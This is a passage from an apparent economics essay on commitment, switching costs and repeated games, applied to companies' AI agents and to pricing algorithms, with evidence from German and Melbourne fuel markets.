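So far, each side has known the other's costs. In practice, a company can easily exaggerate its own. If the supplier's real cost is 31 but the manufacturer believes it is 81, the manufacturer will accept R in a dispute it could have won. If the real cost is 81 and the manufacturer doesn't believe it, both may hold out and earn nothing while they do. A sceptical partner could ask how often the company has changed its agent and what it spent on testing each time.

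Uncertainty can also lead both sides to hold out and lose everything. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reworks a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which two players each demand a share of a fixed sum. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns whether backing down is free or costs more than the whole sum. Let q be the chance that it is expensive. There is always an equilibrium in which both players demand too much, each gambling that it will be stuck while the other is free to concede. If both are stuck, they lose everything. This happens with probability q², which is 9 percent if q is 0.3 and 81 percent if q is 0.9. When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of this outcome.

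Making the costs public before anyone has to concede doesn't remove the risk if each cost is still either zero or prohibitive. But Dutta shows that the risk can disappear if the costs may take any value in between and the players observe them with a very small error. A greedier demand then makes the other side less likely to concede, which discourages such demands. In this version, players who face the same uncertain cost always reach agreement. Two companies whose agents run on the same developer's model might be close to this case, since a rise in the price of retraining would affect both.

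Dutta illustrates public costs with the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand how the public would react, but large rallies soon showed that Hazare would lose many supporters if he retreated. The government had less to lose and backed down. The cost of changing a company's AI agents is rarely so visible.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) also derives commitment from the cost of conceding. In its model, players agree immediately if they know each other well enough to renegotiate any plan that would hurt them both.

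The action itself may also be hard to observe. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even slight noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. If the second player is already sure what the first will do, it will attribute any surprising observation to error, so the first player gains nothing by committing to something else. This matters for AI agents because a partner sees their messages but not their instructions or weights. Daily dealings over a long period should reduce the problem, since the partner can compare many messages before deciding what policy the agent is following.

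Uncertainty about timing does less harm. Caruana and colleagues show that, with two players, the expected losses become negligible when both can revise their demands very often, even if neither knows exactly when the other can do so.

### More than two players

With three or more players, the order of moves can matter again, however often players can change their actions. Caruana and Einav describe a case where player 3 could create a situation that players 1 and 2 would both want to leave immediately. Player 3 would like the result if player 1 left first, but not if player 2 did. Whether player 3 acts therefore depends on who moves next, even if the turns are very short, and that decision can change the outcome of the whole game.

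Bargaining over a fixed sum is an exception if the players receive their shares only at the deadline. Caruana and colleagues prove that any number of players then agree immediately, in whatever order they move, as long as they can revise their demands often and conceding becomes steadily more expensive. If three companies' costs of conceding are always in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, they get a half, a third and a sixth of the total. When the revenue arrives daily instead, the proof covers only two players. With three, a company that lowers its demand to reach an agreement may prompt another to change its own demand, and the first company may lose too much revenue in the meantime for the concession to be worth its cost.

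## Games without a known end: what patient agents can sustain

The results on cheating and holding out depend on a known last day, which lets both sides work out when a change will stop being worth its cost. Many business relationships have no such day. A supply contract may renew automatically every year until one side leaves, and neither side knows when that will be. The main theorem about games without a known end is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published it.

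### The ordinary folk theorem

When changing actions is free, the theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that some mixture of the outcomes in the payoff table produces them. They must also be *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if all the others tried to keep its payoff down. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who discount the future. It also shows that players in a long game with a known end can sustain nearly the same range of payoffs if they are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

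In Prisoner's Dilemma A, each company can guarantee itself 2 a day by always defecting. The companies can sustain mutual cooperation, for 3 each, and mutual defection, for 2 each. They can also come close to a three-day cycle in which both cooperate for two days and only the manufacturer defects on the third. In that cycle, the manufacturer averages 3.33 a day and the supplier 2. A deal that gave the supplier less than 2 would fail, because the supplier would do better by defecting every day.

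Threats of punishment sustain these arrangements. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language-model agents, proves a simple version for any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium. Each agent labels every agent, including itself, "good" or "bad". An agent becomes "bad" if it departs from the agreed actions while all the others are still "good", and the agents then revert to the worse equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin's punishments can be harsher but are temporary. The others hold a deviator to its guaranteed payoff for a number of rounds, then return to normal play on terms slightly worse for the deviator. A player that refuses to help punish becomes the next target.

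*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a similar theorem for populations guided by language models, with the same wide range of outcomes.

### Changes that waste payoff

Switching costs alter both of the theorem's conditions, which is easier to see if we measure the cost in rounds. In Lipman and Wang's version for games without an end, the ratio ε/(1 − δ) gives the switching cost as a number of one-round payoffs of 1. It plays the same role as ε/Δ in a game with a fixed end.

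Lipman and Wang use a coordination game with these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If changes were free, two players who alternated between (L,L) and (R,R) would average 2 each. If each change costs a player 5 units of payoff, alternating every round lowers that average to 2 − 5 = −3. Playing L for 100 rounds and then R for 100 lowers it by only 0.05, to 1.95. Patient players therefore lose none of the average payoffs they could reach with free changes, because they can change very rarely.

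Switching costs also make some new average payoffs possible, all of them wasteful. Every cell of the table gives both players the same payoff, so without switching costs their averages are always equal. Suppose instead that each switch subtracts 200 from the switching player's payoff for that round, and that both players always choose L, except that the second leaves it for one round in every 200. The mismatch lowers each player's average payoff by 0.015, and the two switches lower the second player's by another 2. The first player averages 2.985 and the second 0.985.

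The second player keeps making these pointless changes only because the first player would punish it for stopping, and the switching cost makes that punishment harsher.

### Agents that cannot afford to randomise

In some games, a player can protect itself only by being unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices, but one that picks heads or tails with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does.

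Random play requires frequent changes, in half of all rounds on average. Let c be the cost of a change in one-round payoffs. A player might try to save money by repeating its last action with a probability q above one half. An opponent who bets on the repetition then wins 2q − 1 a round on average, so the player's total loss per round is

(2q − 1) + c(1 − q)

If c is below 2, raising q increases this loss, so the player should randomise as if changes were free, losing c/2 a round. If c is above 2, it should set q to 1 and never change, losing 1 a round. The payoff it can guarantee itself falls steadily from 0 to −1 as the cost rises from 0 to 2, and stays at −1 for higher costs.

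Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, prove that this all-or-nothing pattern holds whenever each side has two actions and only one side pays to change. In their model that side pays its opponent, so one side's loss is always the other's gain. The model gives the worst case for a player whose opponents care only about hurting it.

With three actions, the best strategy can lie between choosing evenly at random each round and never changing. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the player should choose all three actions with equal chances if a change costs less than 1, and never change if it costs more than 2. If a change costs between 1 and 2, the player should repeat its last action two thirds of the time and otherwise switch to one particular alternative. After rock, that alternative is scissors, because an opponent who expects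 rock again will want to play paper, which scissors beats. The player then changes in only a third of the rounds, half as often as under equal chances.

This middle course requires a policy that takes the previous action into account. In some security applications, the player must instead use the same probabilities in every round. Such a player should randomise equally when the switching cost is at most 1.5 and never switch when it is higher. At 1.5 it loses 1 per round, compared with about 0.83 for the policy that uses the previous action.

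The player doesn't need to know the exact cost to play well. Tsodikovich and colleagues show that the same policy stays optimal over a range of costs, so a small error in estimating the cost usually doesn't change which policy is best.

Switching costs can hurt a player more when it faces more than one opponent. In a 2024 example by Tsodikovich and colleagues, one player faces two opponents who must choose independently. The player can guarantee itself −0.25 when changing actions is free, about −0.56 when a change costs 0.5, and −1 when it costs 1. As the cost rises, the player's next action becomes easier to predict from its last one, and the two opponents can use that last action to coordinate against it.

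An AI agent can avoid this weakness if its policy includes drawing random numbers, because its actions then vary from round to round at no cost to its company. Systems that someone has to reconfigure before they can act differently still have the weakness. An automated auditor that checks one category of payments until staff point it at another is much like an inspector who has to travel between sites. If switching it is too expensive, anyone who learns which category it is checking can cheat in another.

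### How large the cost has to be

In the coordination game, a player can also partly protect itself by randomising. A player that chooses L a quarter of the time and R three quarters of the time gets 0.75 on average, whichever action the other player chooses. If it has to keep one action, the other player can choose the opposite one and hold it to 0.

A player under this punishment could switch to match its opponent, but the opponent can move away again in the next round. The player would therefore incur the switching cost every round to gain at most 3 each time. In the ordinary folk theorem, a punished player is already doing the best it can against its punishers. Here, only the switching cost stops it from changing its action to get more in the current round.

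Lipman and Wang show that the payoffs very patient players can sustain depend on how ε/(1 − δ) behaves as ε becomes small and δ approaches 1. If the ratio goes to zero, the ordinary folk theorem holds. If it grows without bound, players can waste any amount of payoff, and each can guarantee itself only what its best fixed action would earn against the worst response. The table compares the two cases. The entries for the last three games come from applying the theorem to them.

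| Game | Ratio vanishes | Ratio grows without bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game above | Equal payoffs between 0.75 and 3 | Any pair of payoffs between 0 and 3 |
| Matching pennies | 0 for each | Any pair that adds up to 0 or less, with each at least −1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma A | At least 2 each, and up to 3.33 for one player | The same |
| Prisoner's Dilemma B | At least 1 each, and up to 4.33 for one player | The same |

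On a graph of the two players' payoffs, the set of possible payoffs in the coordination game grows from a line to a square. In the two Prisoner's Dilemmas, this set stays the same, because a player can protect itself by always defecting, which never requires a change of action, and any payoffs that players could reach by wasting money were already possible without waste.

The change between the two cases is gradual, and the weaker protection appears early. It holds whenever a change of action costs more than twice the largest possible difference between a player's best payoff in the table and what its best fixed action guarantees. In the coordination game, that means a ratio above 6. With δ at 0.999, an ε slightly above 0.006 is enough, which is about 0.2 percent of what a player gets from coordinating on L forever. Only more extreme waste, such as the 0.985 above, needs much larger ratios.

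### Players who care only about the long run

Lipman and Wang find a third effect when players are perfectly patient. Each player's payoff is then its average payoff per round over an endless game, minus ε for every change it makes. Gains in a limited number of rounds don't affect the average, but the cost of each change counts in full, so a single change costs more than a player could gain in any fixed number of rounds.

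In Prisoner's Dilemma A, this rules out the three-day cycle. A player that kept changing its action forever would run up unlimited switching costs, so every player must eventually stop. They can't settle on one player exploiting the other, because the exploited player would pay ε once to raise its payoff from 0 to at least 2. Play must therefore end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so neither player can average more than 3, although the ordinary folk theorem allows 3.33.

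The payoffs can still be unequal. If ε is 0.1 and the supplier has to change its action four times before both settle on cooperation, the manufacturer gets 3 and the supplier gets 2.6.

A player can't exploit a victim forever by keeping it uncertain. Suppose both players see the result of a lottery each day, and their agreement uses it to decide whether the exploitation continues. The victim might accept a bad day in the hope of a better arrangement later. But play has to settle at some point, and the chance that it hasn't yet settled shrinks over time. If the victim is still being exploited at a very late date, play hasn't settled on anything better and is very unlikely to do so later. The victim eventually becomes confident enough of this to defect.

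If players discount the future at all, this effect disappears when ε is small enough. They can agree to treat a block of many rounds as one long round and change only between blocks. The longer the block, the smaller the cost of a change relative to the block's payoff. This doesn't help under long-run averages, because only the number of changes matters.

### When costs are averaged too

The third effect also depends on adding up the switching costs while averaging the payoffs. Tsodikovich and colleagues average both in their 2024 article, which makes the lopsided arrangement possible again. Suppose a change costs 3, and the manufacturer and supplier both cooperate for 200 days before the manufacturer alone defects for 100. The manufacturer changes twice in each 300-day cycle, which costs it 0.02 a day. After that cost, it averages about 3.31 a day, and the supplier averages 2. *Characterizations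 of the equilibrium payoffs of inertia supergames*, the 1990 work on very large switching costs, also averages the costs. Lipman and Wang point out that it finds the first two effects but not the third.

Averaging also makes the feasible payoffs easier to calculate. Tsodikovich and colleagues build a game that the players play only once, in which each player chooses a plan for two rounds. A plan's payoff is the average over the two rounds, minus the cost of changing from the first action to the second. In the coordination game each player has four plans, and these are some of the combinations:

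| Plans | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep L | 3 | 3 |
| Both go from L to R | 2 − c | 2 − c |
| First keeps L, second goes from L to R | 1.5 | 1.5 − c |
| First keeps L, second keeps R | 0 | 0 |

The mixtures of all sixteen combinations give exactly the long-run payoffs that the players can reach in the endless game, provided that switching costs the same in both directions. Otherwise, the two-round game includes some payoffs that the players can't reach in the endless game. For instance, if switching from L to R costs c but switching back is free, a player in the endless game can pay c in at most half of all rounds, while in the two-round game it can pay c every time. This probably matters for AI systems, since restoring an earlier version that has already passed its tests should cost less than introducing a new one.

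Tsodikovich and colleagues then prove that perfectly patient players can sustain exactly those feasible payoffs that give each player at least its guaranteed amount. The result also holds approximately for players who discount only a little, as long as the players' payoffs can vary independently. Payoffs can vary this way whenever every player has a switching cost. In the coordination game, for example, switching costs make it possible to reward one player without rewarding the other, because one can be made to switch more often.

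### Whether a higher cost can help

Higher switching costs enlarge this set of sustainable payoffs, but for any combination of payoffs they add, the players could already sustain another that is at least as good for everyone. In this sense, a patient player can't gain from a higher switching cost, even if only its own cost rises. The best outcomes remain sustainable because they require few changes of strategy, while the lowest sustainable payoffs fall.

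This compares ranges of possible outcomes, so a particular company could still do better after its costs rise if its partner then expects a different equilibrium.

In short games, a higher cost can raise even the best payoff a player can hope for. Tsodikovich and colleagues give this example, in which only player 1 pays to change:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 6, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 5, 2 |

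Player 1 earns 1 more from T than from B whatever player 2 does. If changes are free and the game lasts 30 rounds, the players therefore use (T,L) throughout and get 3 each per round. If a change costs player 1 twice that gain, it can start with B and stay there. Player 2's best reply to B is R, and player 1 then gets 5 a round. Moving to T would cost player 1 2 and earn it 1 more for only one round, because player 2 would then go back to L. Commitment decides disputes over formats in the same way when the end is known.

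Impatience can have a similar effect in a game with no end. In another of their examples, player 2 can always get 1, and player 1 can average 2 only by playing an action called B in every round while player 2 plays R. But player 1 could get 4 in one round by moving from B to M, which would leave player 2 with 0. If δ is 0.5 and changing actions is free, player 1 would take the 4, because even the harshest punishment afterwards leaves it with an average of 2.4. Player 2 knows this and won't keep playing R. If a change costs 2, player 1 gains nothing from moving to M, so player 2 can rely on B and keep playing R, and player 1 averages 2.

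A patient player 1 wouldn't need a switching cost to keep it from moving to M. If δ is 0.9, the prospect of years of punishment is enough. Patience and switching costs can both make a promise believable, which helps explain why the cost adds so little when the players are already patient.

### Which assumption fits retraining

Lipman and Wang's assumption better suits an AI agent that needs the same retraining and testing at every revision, however often its company revises it. But because testing takes time, the ratio ε/(1 − δ) can't grow without bound. Suppose a payoff of 1 corresponds to $1,000 a month, a change costs $3,000, and the company can revise its agent no more than once every two weeks. The ratio then can't exceed about 6.4. That is just above the level at which a player in the coordination game can no longer protect itself by randomising, and far below the level required for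 the most wasteful outcomes. The intermediate results are therefore probably more relevant to AI systems than the extreme ones.

The approach of Tsodikovich and colleagues fits a company with a fixed revision schedule, and it also fits cases where the cost of a change falls as the period gets shorter. A company that adjusts its agent slightly every day, and tests only that adjustment, may pay much less per change than one that makes a large revision every month.

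### Cooperation with and without an end date

With a known last day and a small switching cost, companies can cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma A but not in B. Without a known last day, patient companies can cooperate in both. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and its company then switches it to defection for good. In B, switching raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 in every later round, so it is worthwhile unless it costs more than the value of earning 1 forever. The cheater can't wait until switching is no longer worth its cost to the victim, because the expected future is just as long on every day. Cooperation then holds if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as when changes are free. The switching cost doesn't lower this threshold, because a company can still defect from the first day without paying for a change.

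Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in both games, as it is when the end is known. Two pairs of companies with the same payoffs, patience and switching costs could therefore end up differently, one with honest agents and the other with dishonest ones. To predict the outcome, we would have to know what each company expects of its partner and how its agent responds to being cheated.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that what a learning agent can remember and respond to affects the outcome at least as much as how it learns. An agent with no record of past rounds can't punish cheating, so two such agents can't sustain cooperation through threats, however much their companies value the future. Giving an agent that record may do more for cooperation than changing the cost of retraining it.

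## Pricing algorithms: rules that react fast and are revised rarely

Many online shops and petrol stations set prices with software that reacts to competitors within minutes or hours, but they revise the software's instructions far less often. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report, which found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of those used pricing software. Most pricing software in online retail follows simple if-then rules that the seller sets on a dashboard, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below $20".

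A rule like this is a policy, and each price it sets is an action. Changing the rule takes effort, but changing the price takes almost none. When competing sellers cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### Paying to revise or waiting to revise

A company may keep a bad rule because revising it costs money, or because it has to wait for a *revision opportunity*, a time when it can change the rule. Suppose a seller loses $100 a day by keeping its rule. If it can revise the rule at any time for $3,000, the revision pays for itself in 30 days, or in 3 days if the seller loses $1,000 a day.

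Now suppose revisions are free, but the seller gets only five opportunities a year, at random times. It waits 73 days on average for the next one, whether it is losing $100 a day or $1,000. When the opportunity comes, it will revise the rule even to gain one dollar.

Whether a seller has to pay or wait to revise its pricing rule, the rule creates commitment, because a rival can count on it staying in force. But a seller that can pay to revise will do so if a rival makes the old rule expensive enough to keep. A seller that has to wait is stuck with the rule until then, however much it loses.

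AI systems can face both delays and costs when changing strategy. A fixed release schedule or a queue for safety testing makes a company wait to release an update. If its managers can pay for a faster review, the delay becomes a cost.

Economists call a game *asynchronous* if the players can change their actions at different times. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole modelled firms that take turns, with each firm's choice fixed while its rival decides. Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui studied similar timing in coordination games in 1997. A player that moves while the other can't change its action can respond to what the other is already doing instead of guessing what it will do next. It also knows that the other will respond to its choice.

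### Why matching replaces low prices

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, use this timing for whole pricing rules. (The final version will appear in *American Economic Review: Insights*.) In their simplest model, two sellers can each charge a high price or a low one. The high price is the one that maximises their joint profit, and the low price is what they would charge in a single round. A rule sets a seller's price according to the rival's current price, so only four rules are possible:

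| Rule | If the rival's price is low | If the rival's price is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Always low** | Low | Low |
| **Always high** | High | High |
| **Match** | Low | High |
| **Reverse** | High | Low |

The rules react so quickly that profits depend only on the prices they settle on. Each seller can revise its rule at random times. When it does, it can first try a few prices to see how the rival's rule responds. It then picks its own rule and opening prices.

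The sellers' payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperating. With the payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemma B, each seller gets 3 a day if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one is low, the cheaper seller gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose seller 1 uses "always low" and seller 2 has an opportunity to revise its rule:

1. Seller 2 gets 1 a day from "always low" and also 1 a day from "match", because seller 1's price is low in either case. With either of the other rules it would charge the high price alone and get 0.
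2. Later, seller 1 has its own opportunity. If seller 2 uses "always low", seller 1 can't get more than 1. But if seller 2 is matching, seller 1 can match too and open with the high price. Seller 2's software follows, and both get 3.
3. So "match" earns seller 2 as much as "always low" until seller 1's next revision, and more afterwards. Seller 2 could also keep "always low" and leave it to seller 1 to start matching, but that would delay the higher payoff by one more revision.
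4. Once both are matching at the high price, neither wants to leave. A seller that cuts its price gets 5 only for the moment it takes the other's software to follow, and then 1.

A seller that starts with "always high" fares worse at first, but the sellers still end up at the high price:

| Latest revision | Seller 1's rule | Seller 2's rule | Payoffs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 2 undercuts | Always high | Always low | 0, 5 |
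| Seller 1 stops being exploited | Match | Always low | 1, 1 |
| Seller 2 matches and opens high | Match | Match | 3, 3 |

With five opportunities a year for each seller, the first two stages last 73 days each on average.

The high price is the only lasting outcome in both Prisoner's Dilemmas, even in B, where costly actions and a known last day rule out cooperation.

*Pricing with algorithms* gives the exact condition. It uses two ratios:

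x = incentive to cheat / (payoff if both cooperate − payoff if both defect)

y = incentive to punish / (payoff if both cooperate − payoff if both defect)

If y is greater than x, prices always end up high. The same comparison decides whether costly actions allow cooperation in a game with a known end. Lamba and Zhuk also show that y is greater than x under linear demand and a common "discrete choice" formula, two standard descriptions of how customers respond to prices.

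But cooperation usually survives even when the incentive to cheat is larger. The only other possible outcome is that the sellers take turns undercutting each other, switching places at each revision. This requires y to be below x²/4. In B, x is 1 and y is 0.5, so it can't happen. If the undercut seller got 0.6 instead of 0, y would be 0.2 and alternation would be possible, but at an interest rate of 5 percent, only if each seller revised its rule once every 8 to 52 years.

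This argument depends on revisions being free when they come. A seller that moves from "always low" to "match" gains nothing until its rival follows, but it loses nothing either. If every revision cost ε, the seller would have to pay now for a gain of 2 a day that would start only if and when the rival also paid to switch. A high enough cost could therefore keep two sellers at low prices. This is an inference from the model, but it suggests that having to wait to revise and having to pay to revise can have opposite effects on the same market.

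### More prices and longer memories

With three possible prices there are 27 rules, and with four there are 256. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, prove a weaker result for any number of evenly spaced prices. Both sellers get at least the competitive payoff, and at least one of them eventually gets at least

(1 − β) · (profit one step below the high price) + β · (profit at the high price)

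where profit means what each seller earns if both charge that price. The weight β shows how much a seller cares about what happens after the next revision. It equals μ/(r + μ), where μ is the average number of opportunities a year and r is the interest rate. With an interest rate of 5 percent and five opportunities a year, β is about 0.99, so this minimum is very close to the profit at the high price. The other seller may get much less, because with several prices the sellers can also settle on an unequal division.

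These results concern *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which a seller's choice of rule depends only on the rival's current rule. If sellers can also take past rules into account, many more outcomes are possible. Lamba and Zhuk calculated the subgame perfect equilibria for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each seller gets 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With β at 0.4, the high price was still the only outcome. With β at 0.85, a wide range of payoffs became possible, including 1 for each seller from always charging the low price.

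To keep prices low, though, the sellers would have to punish each other for offering to match. Suppose both use "always low" and one of them tries "match". To discourage this, later play has to hold that seller to an average of 1, even though the other gets at least 1.15. In one sequence Lamba and Zhuk constructed, the next thirteen revisions all choose "always low", followed by "always high", "always low", "always high", two more of "always low" and ten of "always high". They find it unrealistic that sellers would expect this of each other. That is a reasonable judgement about what people would do, but it makes the case for inevitable high prices depend on ruling out complicated expectations as well as on the timing.

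The economist Bruno Salcedo reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without restricting sellers to Markov strategies. Lamba and Zhuk say his main result holds only in the limit as β approaches zero, meaning that revisions become extremely rare. They object that real markets are far from this limit. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a β of 0.5 means one revision every 20 years, and a β of 0.1 means one every 180 years.

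Neither Salcedo's model nor Lamba and Zhuk's shows that high prices are inevitable when owners revise their rules several times a year and those rules can depend on the past. Salcedo lets sellers use history, but the result requires almost permanent rules. Lamba and Zhuk allow realistic revision rates but leave out history.

The model should also apply to the manufacturer's and supplier's forecasting agents if the companies' contract has no known end and each company can find out how the other's agent responds. Finding out how a pricing rule responds takes at most one trial per price. But a language model's behaviour can depend on the wording of a message or on something that happened a month ago, so a few trials may not reveal whether it matches.

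### One fast firm and one slow one

In Lamba and Zhuk's model, both sellers look ahead and have equally fast software. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a market where only one firm has a pricing algorithm and its rival cares only about current profit. In standard theories of collusion, prices would fall to the competitive level, because threats about the future don't deter a firm that ignores the future.

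A period in their model is the time between two price changes by the slower rival. The algorithm has two features:

- *Speed*, α, is the share of the period that is left after the algorithm has reacted. If the algorithm can change its price every 15 minutes and the rival every hour, α is 3/4.
- *Commitment* is the chance that the algorithm stays unchanged into the next period, multiplied by the weight its owner puts on that period. If prices change daily and the owner revises the algorithm about once a month, the chance is roughly 0.97.

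Brown and MacKay calculate the results for two similar products with no production costs. In the table, "speed" means an instant reaction, and "commitment" means full commitment by a perfectly patient owner.

| What the algorithm provides | Its price | Rival's price | Its owner's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
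| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| *Full collusion, for comparison* | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment alone, the algorithm's owner can set a higher price and rely on the rival to raise its own price somewhat in response. The rival stays slightly cheaper and gets most of the benefit. With speed alone, the rival sets a higher price because it knows the algorithm will respond to any price it chooses. The algorithm then undercuts the rival slightly, and the algorithm's owner gets most of the benefit.

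An algorithm that reacts fast and is rarely revised can follow a rule that charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15 and otherwise switches at once to whatever price is best for its owner. If the rival departs from 2.15, its best price is 1.14. The algorithm would then charge 1.05, and the rival would earn 0.76, the same as it earns by charging 2.15. Because the punishment comes within the current period, it works even on a rival that ignores future periods.

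The owner needs commitment because it, too, is tempted to undercut its rival. Once the rival is charging 2.15, the owner would earn most by cutting its own price to about 1.38, which would raise its profit for that period from 1.21 to about 1.44. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. In Brown and MacKay's model, the owner can't make this cut because it has to wait for a chance to change its algorithm. A switching cost above 0.23, about a fifth of one period's profit, would also prevent the cut, by making it unprofitable. That is a very small sum if a period is an hour or a day.

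The owner can also gain from a less extreme advantage. With full commitment, a speed of roughly one half is enough for it to earn more than its share under full collusion. Customers can be worse off than under collusion, because the algorithm pushes the rival's price above the collusive level to send customers to its owner. Adding firms reduces the effect only gradually. With ten slower rivals, prices are still 18 percent above the competitive level.

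If the algorithm instead punishes by matching the rival's price, and reacts instantly, both firms charge the collusive price of 2 whatever the level of commitment. A strongly committed owner would therefore prefer the harsher rule, because it yields 1.21 rather than 1.

The rival doesn't have to know that it faces an algorithm. Brown and MacKay also model a rival that keeps moving its price in whichever direction last raised its profit. If both firms learned this way, they would end up at the competitive price of 1. But if one firm instead uses an algorithm that instantly cuts its price in proportion to the rival's cuts, those cuts win the rival few customers and look unprofitable, so the rival's price climbs to 1.73.

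All these results depend on one firm being faster. If both firms' software were equally fast, neither firm could punish the other before the other had a chance to respond.

### People and language models choosing rules

Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how people choose pricing rules when they can't revise them during play. They paired 966 participants, who each used a dashboard to build a rule for a 50-round market. Prices ran from 2 to 10, and the cheaper seller made the only sale in each round. Participants played five markets and could revise their rules between markets. The rules couldn't refer to the round number, so nobody could program a last-round price cut.

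Participants could build 67,068 effectively different rules, and any common price from 2 to 10 can be a Nash equilibrium. In Lamba and Zhuk's argument against low prices, a seller switches to "match" because the rival will see the change and respond before the seller's own next revision. That argument doesn't apply here, because both sellers choose their rules at the same time.

Prices were above 2 even without prompting. They rose further when the dashboard warned sellers about price wars, and were highest when it also offered a one-click matching rule and recommended an opening price of 10. Chatbot advice made no significant difference on its own and added nothing to the warning's effect. By making the same suggestion to all sellers, a software provider can therefore give them the common expectations that the theory does not specify, without any contact between them.

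Hillenbrand and colleagues then let language models play the same game against each other. Models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than people, mostly by choosing matching rules. Models without that ability more often chose to undercut and ended up with low prices. So if sellers let more capable models choose the rule, prices could rise without anyone intending it, at least in a market this simple.

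### What happened in real markets

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in an article of the same name. Assad and colleagues tracked how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

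Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often help stations pay for new technology. They found that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 percent compared with areas where none had.

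After adoption, stations in these areas were more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the part of a matching rule that punishes a rival. The lack of an effect at stations without competitors makes it unlikely that the software simply predicted demand better. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company broke competition law.

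In Melbourne, the opposite change in technology also raised prices. Until 2016, the five largest fuel retailers sent their stations' prices to the company Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes and could see each other's. The Australian competition authority sued, arguing that this helped them coordinate. Coles, one of the five, left the service in April 2016 under the settlement. Informed Sources then sent people to record prices at about three quarters of Coles's stations once a day, so the other four could still monitor Coles, but Coles no longer got frequent updates on their prices.

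Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, compared daily prices at individual stations before and after Coles left. They expected Coles to become a price leader, because a firm that can't see its rivals' moves can't react to them and is therefore committed to its price for longer. Their simplest model has two firms at opposite ends of a street. Its predictions are close to what happened:

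| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise in Coles's price compared with rivals'** | 2 times as large | 1.7 times as large (5.9 and 3.4 cents a litre) |
| **Coles's profit** | Up 12.5 percent | Up 4 percent |
| **Rivals' profits** | Up 56 percent | Up 38 to 77 percent |

The observed price changes, measured as changes in margins over wholesale costs, were roughly half the size of the earlier margins. Coles lost a third of its market share, and its rivals' shares grew by 45 percent on average. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), Coles also changed its prices much less often and responded less to nearby competitors.

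Byrne and colleagues could isolate the effect of the change unusually well because they knew its date and found no other large shock to the market at the time. Their results support the idea that unequal speed raises prices. A committed firm also gained far less than the faster ones, as in Brown and MacKay's example with commitment only.

Pricing software can lower prices too. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff compared prices in online retail before and after sellers began using such software. The sellers cut their own prices by 17 percent on average, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. But some software companies developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose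 by 11.4 percent.

Resetting produces cycles in which sellers undercut each other until one raises its price and the undercutting starts again. Maskin and Tirole had shown that such cycles can arise when firms take turns setting prices, but Musolff found that a model in which sellers choose whole rules fits the data better. That model implies that prices would average the monopoly level over a cycle if resetting spread, though cycles were still rare in the data. The effect of software on prices therefore depends heavily on which rule its owner chooses.

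### Learned collusion, fast reaction or rare revision

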